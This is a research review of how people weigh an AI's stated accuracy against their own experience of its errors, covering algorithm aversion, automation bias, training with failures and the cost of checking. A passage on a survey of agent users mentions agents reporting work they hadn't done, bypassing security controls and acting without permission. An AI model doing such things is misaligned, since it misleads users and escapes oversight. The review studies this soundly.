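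Even for belief, the rule is far from exact. Before any feedback, it predicts a 30-point difference between people who read a figure of 90% and people who read 60%. In the groups whose model was right 55% of the time, the difference was 2.7 points. Participants were judging individual predictions, each with a profile and a confidence score, so they had much more to go on than the general figure.

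### What the rule implies at a 2% error rate

Suppose again that an AI errs in 2% of uses, that a check takes a minute, and that an uncaught error wastes 100 minutes. A user who gives "98% accurate" the same weight as 20 past uses starts with 0.4 imagined errors in those 20. After 20 real uses without an error, she estimates the error rate at 0.4/40, or 1%, which is the break-even point for checking. After one more use without an error, she stops checking. About 65% of users will see no errors in their first 21 uses.

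A user who meets one error in her first 20 uses estimates the error rate at 1.4/40, or 3.5%. She would check the AI's answers even if an error wasted only 30 minutes, although she shouldn't. Without the stated figure, she would put the rate at 5%, and a user who had met no errors would put it at zero. The figure reduces the harm from an unlucky or lucky start, but it doesn't prevent either user's mistake.

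If she gave the stated figure the weight of 500 cases, her estimate would be 1.9% after 20 clean uses and 2.1% after one error, and she would make the right choice both times. So an accurate figure protects users from sampling error only if they give it far more weight than participants in the dating experiments seem to have done.

### Learning case by case

People also change their behaviour when they see individual errors rather than a summary of them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) set the error rate of an AI that produced diagrams at 10%, 30% or 50%. Their 577 participants used it less when they saw more errors.

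In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy from case to case. They gave 240 people a simulated AI assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants were not given any accuracy figures. Each task had ten cases. In each case, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

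Biswas and colleagues used a version of the past-cases rule as their benchmark, but they worked out the number of cases from each person's own answers. Before each task, they asked her what she would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what she would believe if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 70% and answers 73% and 63% is acting as if she had seen 9 past cases. 70% of 9 is 6.3, so one more case would bring her to (6.3 + 1)/10, or 73%, if the AI is right and 6.3/10, or 63%, if it is wrong. The further apart her two answers are, the fewer past cases they imply.

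People's estimates then moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own answers implied. Slow updating would make people more likely to keep believing an accurate stated figure after a few unlucky cases, but also an inflated one after a few revealing errors.

The true fraction may be higher than one half, because people's answers to hypothetical questions are noisy, and noise in a predictor makes its estimated effect smaller. An average of one half could also come from some people who update fully and others who never change their answer. *The Belief Update Gate* separates these groups by examining whether a person's reported beliefs move at all and, if so, how far.

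Biswas and colleagues also found that beliefs carry over between tasks. People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. General optimism about AI could explain some of this. But when the analysis left out people's beliefs, the assistant's true accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, which optimism can't explain because the order of tasks was random.

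Treating a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark seems too strict. An assistant that is good at one task may well be better than average at another, so some carry-over is reasonable. Carry-over becomes a problem when the tasks have little in common. A user who has had a month of excellent travel plans may start a grammar task with too much trust, and would then weigh a stated figure for grammar against a record that has nothing to do with grammar.

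A figure can also change people's beliefs without changing what they do. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who got extra information thought an AI was right 71% of the time when it recommended "over 21", while other participants thought it was right 65% of the time. The true rate was 73%. But the extra information didn't meaningfully change how people revised their own judgments in response to the AI's advice.

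Stated accuracy had a larger effect when people had several AIs to choose from. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, offered participants ten AI systems of varying quality. Showing accuracy scores helped people avoid the bad systems, but didn't change how often they delegated a decision. Over the rounds, people without the scores learned only a little. Even when told everything about each system's quality, participants delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating everything.

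### When the label contradicts the record

In lottery experiments, researchers can make a description false and see how long people go on using it. In *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*, Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016) had people choose 100 times between a sure 2 points and a gamble that paid 5 points or nothing. After each choice, people saw the outcomes of both options. The buttons were blank for some people, showed the correct odds for others, and showed the wrong odds for the rest.

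When the gamble paid 80% of the time, people chose it in 85% of trials with blank buttons, 94% with correct labels and 70% with false labels that put the chance at 20%. When it paid 20% of the time, they chose it in 21% of trials with blank buttons, 24% with correct labels and 40% with false labels. The false labels still affected choices in the last 20 trials, after people had seen at least 80 outcomes that contradicted them.

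Another experiment, with 240 people, tested how false a label can be before people ignore it. The gamble paid 4 points half the time, whatever its label, and the alternative was a guaranteed 2 points.

| Chance of winning on the label | Chose the gamble in the last 20 trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 41% |
| 25% | 33% |
| No label | 50% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 99% | 52% |

Labels of 25% and 75% moved people more than labels of 1% and 99%, though the difference between 75% and 99% was not quite statistically significant. People seem to discount labels they find implausible. This could explain why, in the dating experiments, reading 90% made little difference after a record of 55%. It doesn't explain why reading 60% still mattered after a perfect record, because in the lottery people discounted labels in both directions.

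The labels also affected what people remembered. When Weiss-Cohen and colleagues removed the labels and asked how often the gamble had paid, people whose labels had shown higher odds remembered more wins, although everyone had seen wins exactly half the time. A user who has read "99% accurate" may likewise remember the AI being right more often than it was.

In the model that best fitted these choices, the description started with full weight and fell to between 15% and 30%. The 20-case rule gives a similar figure after 100 trials, when the 20 imagined cases would have a weight of 20/120, or 17%. But for a heavy user who has seen 3,000 cases, the rule gives the stated figure a weight of less than 1%, while in the model its weight levels off. This is partly because the model allows for the description to become true again at any time. The labels also stayed on the buttons throughout, whereas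 few people see an accuracy figure every time they use an AI.

None of these gambles had a rare outcome, but Weiss-Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) that did. People in it had a correct description of the odds as well as feedback, yet they still chose as if they underweighted the rare outcome, just as people do with feedback alone. Lejarraga and Gonzalez concluded that people ignore descriptions when they have experience. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues object that a correct description adds nothing that people can't learn from enough feedback, so its influence would be hard to see.

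### Warnings before and after safe use

A description is more useful when it covers something people haven't experienced. According to Weiss-Cohen and colleagues' summary, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) warned people about a bad outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Most participants never experienced it, but the warning still influenced their choices, and its influence lasted even when they had seen the warning only briefly.

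Under the 20-case rule, a user reaches the same estimate whether the stated figure comes before or after a run of clean uses. Someone who reads "98% accurate" and then has 100 clean uses puts the error rate at 0.4/120, or 0.3%, and so does someone who has the 100 clean uses first.

But the timing of a warning can affect which errors a user finds. When an uncaught error wastes 100 minutes, someone who reads the figure on her first day checks at least her first 20 outputs, and has a 33% chance of finding an error in them. Someone who hasn't read it and has met no errors sees no reason to check. If she notices one in five errors without checking, she has an 8% chance of noticing any in her first 20 outputs.

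After 100 uses, about 67% of users who never check will have noticed no errors. If they first read the stated figure then, they will combine it with a record that looks perfect, estimate the error rate at 0.3%, and carry on without checking. An early warning works better in this example because it leads users to collect better evidence, even though they weigh that evidence in the same way.

### Notices that an AI can make mistakes

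Many AI products carry a general notice that the AI can make mistakes. The notice gives no probability, so the 20-case rule can't be applied to it. It is true of an AI that errs once in 10,000 answers and of one that errs once in three. Because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike, it can't help a user decide which ones to check.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) compared disclaimers on information about AI, finance and medicine. The AI disclaimers didn't substantially reduce people's trust or their belief that the information was correct. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.24 on average for AI, almost the same as for finance and medicine. The rating was 3.11 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no notice.

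That last number is a reason to doubt the measure, because people who had seen no disclaimer can't have been influenced by one. A rating of around 3.1 probably reflects how people answer such questions in general. If so, the banner had no detectable influence, and the other notices had very little. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information.

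Other evidence is more favourable to disclaimers. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites two studies in which disclaimers made users more cautious and kept them from relying too much on AI, but it also cites research in which experienced users were often unaffected.

Experience may weaken the effect of a general notice about errors simply because the notice is easy to reconcile with a good record. A user who has seen no errors in 200 answers can agree that the AI sometimes makes mistakes and still estimate the rate at 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a one-minute check is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than 10,000 minutes, or about a week.

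## Why a visible error can also reduce reliance too much

In lottery experiments, people who learn from experience tend to give rare bad outcomes too little weight. Someone who did the same with an AI's errors would rely on it too much. Research on algorithm aversion seems to show the opposite. People with this aversion avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperforms the alternative, and so rely on it too little.

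Both findings can be true because the algorithms in aversion studies err far more often than once in 50 cases, and people usually decide whether to use them just after seeing them make mistakes.

### Betting on a model after seeing its mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In three of them, people played a business school's admissions officer. They read a real applicant's details, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful that student had been, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. In the other two experiments, people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers.

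In four of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to first see the model's forecasts, a person's forecasts (usually their own), both or neither. Those who saw forecasts went through 10 or 15 cases and learned the right answer after each one. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their bonus. In the first experiment, the bonus was $1 for each of ten new forecasts that fell within 5 percentiles of the truth.

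People who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had seen both sets of forecasts, although in 83% of cases they had seen the model do better. The last column below gives the difference, estimated from the reported test statistics by assuming that about half of the people compared chose the model.

| Task | People | Extra error in the person's forecasts | Drop in choosing the model after seeing both |
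|---|---|---|---|
| Business students, own forecasts | 361 | 15% | About 41 points |
| Business students, own forecasts, three bonus rules | 206 | 29% | No comparison group |
| Airline passengers, own forecasts | 410 | 97% | About 13 points |
| Airline passengers, own forecasts, repeated | 1,036 | 90% | About 16 points |
| Business students, another person's forecasts | 354 | 15% | About 24 points |

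The drop was smaller in the airline task, where the model's error was about half that of people. Perhaps a large enough advantage makes up for visible mistakes. But the airline experiments also took place online and paid participants for a single forecast, so the size of the advantage may not be the reason.

People who saw a human forecaster's mistakes did not choose the human significantly less often, even though those mistakes were larger than the model's. In the first experiment, people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 on a five-point scale, on average, compared with about 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly differed between the two groups.

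This doesn't contradict the lottery results, because the model's errors were common. In the first experiment, its forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so only about 18% of them fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. In the airline task, it got 12% of the ranks exactly right. If every miss counts as an error, successes were rare, and the description-experience gap would predict that people give them too little weight.

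Still, the frequency of errors doesn't explain why people preferred a forecaster who made even larger ones.

### Forty rounds with an algorithm that is right 70% of the time

Frequent errors don't always make people stop using an algorithm. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked 143 students to forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. Each time, the students could make their own forecast or leave it to an algorithm that they knew was right 70% of the time. They had answered a test question about this accuracy before starting.

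Students earned 50 cents for each correct forecast, whether they or the algorithm made it. Guessing is right about half the time, so it earns €10 on average over 40 rounds, while always delegating earns €14. Students could also do the algorithm's calculation by hand, but this was laborious and could at best match the algorithm. Only five did so consistently.

After each round, students saw how the price had moved and how much they would have earned by always delegating. They delegated 25% of forecasts to the algorithm in the first five rounds, 42% in the next five and 51% in the last five. Nearly all of the increase came in the first half. Reliance doubled even though an algorithm with this success rate makes about 12 errors in 40 rounds.

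The design may explain part of the contrast with Dietvorst and colleagues' results. Participants in Dietvorst's study chose once, shortly after a trial period, for all the forecasts that counted, whereas Filiz and colleagues' students could change their minds every round. Aversion measured once, after 10 or 15 cases, might have faded if people had kept using the model and seeing the results.

The students were also reluctant before they had seen any errors. Only 28% delegated in the first round, when all they knew about the algorithm's performance was its stated accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues gave people no such figure and described the model as the work of "thoughtful analysts". Reading that an algorithm fails 30% of the time may also put people off, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

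Chance can explain some of the slow learning. If a student guesses every round and the algorithm's successes come at random, there is a 36% chance that after five rounds the algorithm has done no better than she has. That chance falls to about 12% after 20 rounds and 4% after 40. But students still made 49% of the forecasts themselves in the last five rounds, so most of the remaining reluctance must have another cause.

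Filiz and colleagues suggest that students started out overconfident and that feedback corrected this. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the students' choices and did not ask students to estimate their own accuracy. The study also had no group without feedback, so some students may have started delegating because they were tired of forecasting.

### Comparing the algorithm with oneself

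Whether someone should use an algorithm depends on how good the alternative is, and people often misjudge their own accuracy. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, participants estimated how often the model's predictions and their own would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth.

| Forecasts people had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
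| Their own | 48% | 27% |
| The model's | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual share, all participants | 18% | 14% |

People who had seen only the model's forecasts had the most accurate view of the model, yet they were the only group that rated it below themselves. They had learned that the model was worse than they had imagined, but had not learned the same about themselves. A user who tests an AI on problems whose answers she already knows is in the same position, because she counts its mistakes but never tests herself.

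This can't be the whole explanation. People who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated that the model would do better but mostly bet on themselves. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the person chose the person.

The experiment with three bonus rules provides better evidence that self-confidence matters. All 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, but some earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is easier than coming within 5. They were more confident in their own forecasts than the other participants were (3.2 compared with 2.7 on a five-point scale) and less likely to choose the model, though their confidence in the model was about the same. Since everyone had watched the model in the same way, its errors can't explain the difference.

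In the last experiment, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it, so aversion can occur even when people aren't comparing the model with themselves. But people were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, which suggests that comparing it with themselves makes the aversion worse.

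Overconfidence can also lead users to give up on a good AI after a rare error. For example, suppose an AI is right 98% of the time, and its user is right 90% of the time on her own but believes she is right 97% of the time. If she sees exactly one error in her first 20 uses, as about 27% of users would, the AI's observed accuracy is 95%, which is lower than what she believes hers to be. She goes back to doing the work herself, and her error rate rises from 2% to 10%. If she had known her own accuracy, she would have kept using the AI.

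She hasn't overweighted the error, since one in 20 is 5%. Her mistake comes from relying on a short record and overestimating her own ability, and the hot stove effect then keeps her from discovering it. This kind of overconfidence matters less when she is deciding whether to check the AI's work, because the alternative isn't doing the work herself.

### Expecting machines to be perfect

People might also react strongly to an algorithm's errors because they expect machines not to make any. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but got about 2.

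People who had seen the model perform expected it to get 15 or 16 states right, about half as many as people who had not seen it perform. But people who had made their own forecasts also expected about half as many correct answers from themselves, 8 or 9 instead of 17. The model's errors therefore reduced expectations by no greater a proportion than people's own errors did, although the drop in the number of expected correct answers was about twice as large for the model.

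Every group thought that the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast. This doesn't support some writers' earlier suggestion that people choose a human because only a human seems to have a chance of being exactly right. Even among people who thought the model was more likely to be perfect, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

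Another possibility is that errors disappoint people who had hoped for perfection. In the smaller airline experiment, people rated how well the model had done compared with their expectations, from 1 ("much worse") to 5 ("much better"). Those who had seen its forecasts gave average ratings of 3.0 and 3.1, so they don't seem to have been disappointed. But they answered at the end of the experiment and may have forgotten what they had expected.

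People may instead think that machines don't learn from mistakes. Participants rated human forecasters as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they were right, an error by the model would be a stronger sign of future errors than an error by a human. But people in the experiment with three bonus rules barely improved, missing by an average of 29.1 percentiles in the 15 practice forecasts and 28.6 in the ten that counted.

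If users expect perfection, their first error should affect them most, because later errors only confirm that the AI is fallible. If they react mainly to whatever happened recently, the tenth error should affect them about as much as the first.

### When the last error is still fresh

Relying heavily on recent outcomes can make a person overreact to an error and still give errors too little weight most of the time. Suppose a user learns every outcome immediately, and each one moves her estimate of the error rate one fifth of the way towards 1 if the AI was wrong, or towards 0 if it was right. As before, a check takes 1 minute and an uncaught error wastes L minutes.

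After a long run without errors, her estimate is close to zero. An error raises it to about 20%, and each correct output then multiplies it by 0.8. After k correct outputs, it is

0.2 × 0.8^k

At L = 100, she checks whenever her estimate is above 1%. At L = 30, she checks whenever it is above 3.3%.

| Correct outputs since the error | Estimated error rate | Error costs 30 minutes | Error costs 100 minutes |
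|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Checks | Checks |
| 5 | 6.6% | Checks | Checks |
| 8 | 3.4% | Checks | Checks |
| 9 | 2.7% | Skips the check | Checks |
| 13 | 1.1% | Skips the check | Checks |
| 14 | 0.9% | Skips the check | Skips the check |

At L = 100, she therefore checks for 14 uses after an error and then stops. If the AI errs in 2% of uses, the chance that at least one of the last 14 outputs was wrong is 1 − 0.98^14, or about 25%. She therefore checks about a quarter of the time, even though a check saves more time on average than it takes. Over 1,000 uses, she spends about 250 minutes on checks and loses about 1,500 minutes to errors in the outputs she didn't check. Checking every output would have taken 1,000 minutes.

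At L = 30, she should never check, but she checks for nine uses after each error, or about 17% of the time. She loses around 70 minutes over 1,000 uses compared with never checking. With the same habit, she relies on the AI far too much when errors are serious and slightly too little when they are minor.

Her estimate averages exactly 2% over a long period, but it is below 2% about 80% of the time and far above it for a short while after each error. A researcher who watched her just after an error would conclude that she overreacts to errors, while one who looked at a year of her work would find that she usually ignores them.

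The pattern depends on errors being rare. If the AI erred in 30% of uses, she would seldom go long without seeing an error, and she would underestimate the error rate only slightly more than half the time. In experiments with frequent errors, people nearly always have a recent error in mind when they choose.

Recency alone can't explain how the students in Filiz and colleagues' study behaved, however. A student who knew that her guesses were right half the time would delegate whenever she thought the algorithm's error rate was below 50%. Under the rule above, she would delegate in about nine rounds in ten, but the real students delegated in about half of the later rounds. They must also have overrated their own forecasts, or disliked the algorithm for some other reason.

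The one-fifth rule is only an illustration, and the evidence for simple recency is mixed. Late outcomes often predict choices better than early ones, but in the wavy recency effect this pattern reverses for a few trials after a rare loss. Small-sample models predict the same two mistakes at L = 30 and L = 100, but they don't predict that checks cluster just after errors. Records of how many uses have passed since the last error each time a user checks could help show which account is more accurate.

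### Errors by generative AI

The early aversion studies used simple forecasting models, so people may react differently to errors by generative AI. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment with AI-made diagrams, people watched ten demonstrations in which the AI made one, three or five errors. They guessed each time whether the AI would succeed, and then saw a summary of the results. Afterwards, they bid for the chance to use the AI and win 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

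Under the bidding rules, a person's best bid was 50 cents times their estimated chance of success. Someone who based that estimate on the success rate in the demonstrations would have bid 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five. The actual bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents.

People had to write their own instructions for the AI, so their low bids after a single error may reflect doubt that they could do this well rather than an overreaction to the error. No group saw a flawless AI, so the experiment can't show how much the first error mattered. Further errors had a modest effect. Four more errors lowered bids by about 6 cents, when the demonstrations alone would have justified a drop of 20 cents. Even if people had expected to succeed only 60% as often as the demonstrations did, their bids should have fallen by 12 cents.

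Anthis and colleagues expected people to mind errors more on simple diagrams than on complicated ones, because a tool that fails at easy tasks seems unpredictable. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complicated ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A larger difference would have been likely if people expected machines to be perfect at easy tasks.

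Errors on easy tasks lowered people's later ratings of how useful they expected AI to be, but the type of error had no clear effect on what they would pay to use it. In an exploratory analysis of people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, however, those who had seen five errors on easy tasks bid less than those who had seen five on hard tasks.

People react even less to apparent errors that nobody confirms. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people judged whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21, and could revise each judgment after seeing an AI's advice. They were never told the right answers. When they were at least 90% sure and the AI disagreed, they moved an average of 20 to 29 percentage points towards its answer. Many of them evidently did not treat such advice as an obvious mistake.

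Sometimes people in that position hardly changed their answers, as if they had decided that the AI was wrong. They then followed its advice somewhat less on the next photograph, but this association was close to zero with statistical controls. Part of the association without controls probably reflects differences between people, since someone who generally ignores the AI will ignore it on both photographs.

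The experiment provides little evidence about confirmed errors, because many of the AI's apparent mistakes may have been correct. People's first judgments were right 62% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI. Still, the result fits Jones and colleagues' finding that an adviser's record made no detectable difference to people who got no feedback. An error may have to be both visible and confirmed before it reduces reliance much.

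### People who have lived through an agent's failures

A recent survey appears to show the reverse of algorithm aversion. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports the responses of 73 experienced users of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. The survey covered 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent reporting work it hadn't done or bypassing a security control.

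Each participant read examples of five of these kinds of failure, each about 150 words long, and said whether that kind of failure had ever happened to them. They then rated, on five-point scales, how serious the failure was, how easy it was to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate again. This produced 365 sets of ratings, 187 of them from participants who had experienced the failure. The table shows how the other 178 sets differed from those 187.

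| Participant's view of the failure | Seriousness | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible, but not experienced (114) | 0.60 higher | 0.48 lower | 0.87 lower |
| Implausible (64) | 0.84 higher | 0.34 lower, not significant | 0.98 lower |

Mittal and colleagues write that this pattern follows the description-experience gap, but the similarity is loose. The gap is about how much weight people give to an outcome's probability, while these participants rated how bad an outcome was. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to experience a failure, so other factors could explain the pattern.

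One is selection. Suppose 100 people experience the same kind of failure. Fifty rate its seriousness at 5 and stop using agents, and the other 50 rate it at 3 and continue. A survey of current users reaches only those who continued, and the average rating among them is 3. If people who have never had the failure correctly estimate its average seriousness at 4, experience will seem to lower ratings by one point, although nobody has changed their mind. This could have affected the survey, because it recruited people who already delegated to agents, and they reported doing so very often.

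Causation could also run the other way. People who are relaxed about failures probably delegate more, which gives their agents more opportunities to fail.

The failures that people had experienced may also have been milder. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, compared with 1 of the 14 asked about leaks of private information, which participants rated as far more serious. Mittal and colleagues' analysis allowed for differences between kinds of failure, so this contrast can't explain the result by itself. But failures of the same kind can also vary widely in severity. Someone who remembers an agent renaming a file without permission may rate "acting without asking" as minor, while someone without such a memory has to judge from the written example alone.

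People can also report only the failures they noticed. Participants thought the more serious kinds were harder to notice, so some may have experienced serious failures without knowing it. This would explain why people who reported a failure rated it as easier to notice.

Experience may even make a failure actually less serious. People who had experienced a failure tended to suggest practical remedies, such as clearer instructions or more checking, whereas those imagining it more often suggested restricting what the agent could do. One participant had thrown away an agent's changes and redone the fix by hand, but rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. The participant had also made a habit of reviewing the agent's changes before accepting them. A low rating may be accurate if the user has learned to catch the failure with little effort.

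Timing might explain why the survey and the aversion experiments differ. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose whether to use an algorithm within minutes of seeing it err, but a survey reaches most users some time after their last serious failure, and they may have had many successes since. To separate the effect of timing from that of experiencing a failure, researchers could randomly assign people to go through a failure or read about the same one, then record how much they delegate that day and a month later.

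## Turning stated error rates into experience

If people learn about an AI's errors mainly by experiencing them, a company could let new users experience some in training, where the errors do no harm. Psychologists in Berlin tested this idea in several experiments with automated aids. They told all participants that the aid could fail and made sure that some also saw it fail, so the experiments show what experience adds to a warning.

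### Failures during training

Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, the aid raised an alarm, named the cause and suggested a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which appeared for only 10 seconds. Checking took attention away from two smaller jobs they had to do at the same time.

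In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), participants who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. But 21% of participants still followed a false diagnosis, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012).

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey changed the type of failure in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). In training, the aid sometimes raised no alarm when something broke. They analyzed data from 23 engineering students. During an hour of training, the aid handled ten faults correctly for one group but missed two of the ten for the other. The experimenter gave the students feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure they knew about the misses. All the students then worked for another 100 minutes, with 14 faults.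 The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warning only | Warning and two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Items looked up per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Share of the relevant information checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
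| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

By the time of the first miss, students who had only been warned had seen the aid handle 19 faults in a row, and the warning apparently did little to offset that record. After a single miss, though, they did about as well as the others. So the training seems to have let students learn early, when a miss did no harm, what they would have learned anyway. That matters a lot if the first miss could kill someone, and much less if errors do little harm and are easy to notice. The percentages for the first miss correspond to 8 students out of 10 and 2 out of 11, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

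The benefit also didn't spread to other kinds of failure. Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely but were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment that found the reverse. False diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses more carefully, but not to watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

This may have been reasonable, because every diagnosis the students saw from the aid in training had been correct. But it means a training course has to include every kind of error that matters. A lawyer who sees invented court cases in training might check citations carefully and still not look for clauses missing from a summary.

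### One early failure among 88 students

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. All the students practised with an aid that made no errors, but were told that it wasn't perfectly reliable and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half of them, the first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Everyone then saw 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

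Of the 44 students who had not encountered an earlier failure, 9 followed the false diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had encountered one. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not have been if one more student in the second group had followed the false diagnosis.

The effect on checking lasted through the longer, two-hour session. Students whose aid failed early looked up 97.4% of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among the others, so they skipped about a third as much. Their trust ratings dropped sharply after the failure and climbed back slowly as the aid got later diagnoses right, but did not reach the other group's level.

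More checking doesn't always catch the error. Five of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to recognize that it was wrong. When the researchers questioned them, four of the five seemed not to have taken it in. A company that counted clicks on a "view source" button could therefore overestimate how well its users were checking.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid uncritically. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Training greatly reduced some errors, but some people followed bad advice even after experiencing a failure.

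None of these experiments used rare errors. The aid missed 20% of faults in one group's training, and Reichenbach and colleagues put the early failure at the very start of the session. A user who sees 2 errors scattered among 100 training cases might learn less from them.

### Watching simulated outcomes

Simulated experience means showing people a sequence of sampled outcomes instead of, or alongside, a stated probability. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) examined when people judge probability more accurately from experience than from description. They gave people well-known probability problems with and without simulated outcomes. After watching the outcomes, even people who knew little statistics gave accurate answers.

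A simulation can make an AI's error rates easier to understand. Suppose that 1% of a company's invoices are fraudulent, and that an AI flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and 5% of the others. A flagged invoice then has about a 15% chance of being fraudulent, though it is easy to assume the chance is 90%. Among 1,000 invoices, the AI flags 9 of the 10 fraudulent ones and about 50 of the 990 legitimate ones. Someone who clicked through a simulation of those 1,000 invoices could count how many flags were right instead of calculating the probability.

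Hogarth and Soyer contrast "kind" experience, which represents the odds accurately, with descriptions that are hard to understand. By that standard, simulation helps less with a plain error rate. "Wrong in 2% of cases" requires no calculation, and a short simulation would add sampling error to a figure that had none. Simulation would be more useful for questions such as how often an alarm is false, or how many errors to expect in a month's work.

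A more accurate estimate of an AI's reliability also doesn't necessarily help people rely on it appropriately. Hogarth and Soyer studied answers to probability problems, and their participants had no AI whose work they could check. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) likewise concerns beliefs, examining how well users estimate an aid's reliability when researchers vary how much of its work users see and how noticeable its errors are.

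### Which cases to show

A company that wants to train users on an AI with a 2% error rate has to choose between showing how often the AI errs and showing what its errors look like. Suppose it shows each user 100 randomly chosen outputs and marks the errors. Users see two errors on average, but 13% of them see none (0.98^100). Another 27% see one, which suggests an error rate of 1%. At that rate, checking breaks even when an error wastes 100 minutes. But 14% of users see four or more errors, and they would check even when an error wastes only 30 minutes.

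| Training set | Errors in the set | Users who see no error | Error rate it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random outputs | 0.2 on average | 82% | 0% for most users |
| 100 random outputs | 2 on average | 13% | Usually between 0% and 4% |
| 50 outputs, exactly 1 wrong | 1 | None | 2% |
| 10 outputs, exactly 5 wrong | 5 | None | 50% |

The simplest remedy is to set the number of errors in advance. The smallest set that shows a 2% rate exactly is fifty outputs with one error. This removes sampling error, but the lottery experiments by Ungemach, Chater and Stewart suggest that part of the gap would remain. A user who decides from a few remembered cases would still usually recall no errors.

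Users who see one error in 50 outputs also learn very little about what errors look like, and the Berlin experiments suggest that users need to encounter each important kind. If the AI makes five kinds of error, a set that includes one of each and preserves the true error rate needs 250 outputs. At 30 seconds per output, that takes more than two hours.

Going through ten outputs with five errors takes only five minutes, but it suggests that the AI is wrong half the time. Under the rule that counts a stated figure as 20 past cases, "98% accurate" adds 0.4 errors in 20 cases, so a user who has also read that figure would count 5.4 errors in 30 cases and estimate an error rate of 18%.

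If an error wastes 100 minutes, this exaggeration does no harm, because she should check anyway. If an error wastes 30 minutes, she should never check, but with average luck she will check about 330 real uses before her estimate falls below 3.3% and she stops. Those checks take 330 minutes and save about 200. She may also stop using the AI.

The company could tell her that it picked the five errors on purpose, and state the true rate beside them. If she fully believed this, she would learn the rate from the figure and use the examples only to recognize errors. But the examples may still affect her sense of the rate. In the lottery experiments by Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, people who saw a label and a record that contradicted it were influenced by both. They had no explanation for the contradiction, though, and having one might help. In the skin-lesion study, showing confident rather than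 unconfident examples made no detectable difference, but that study measured only ratings.

Feedback on real use avoids the choice between frequency and variety. Suppose the company picks 20 of a user's outputs at random each week, has an expert check them, and sends her the results. Each week's 20 have a 33% chance of including an error, and she has a 96% chance of seeing at least one within eight weeks. The cases come from her own work and include errors she would never have noticed.

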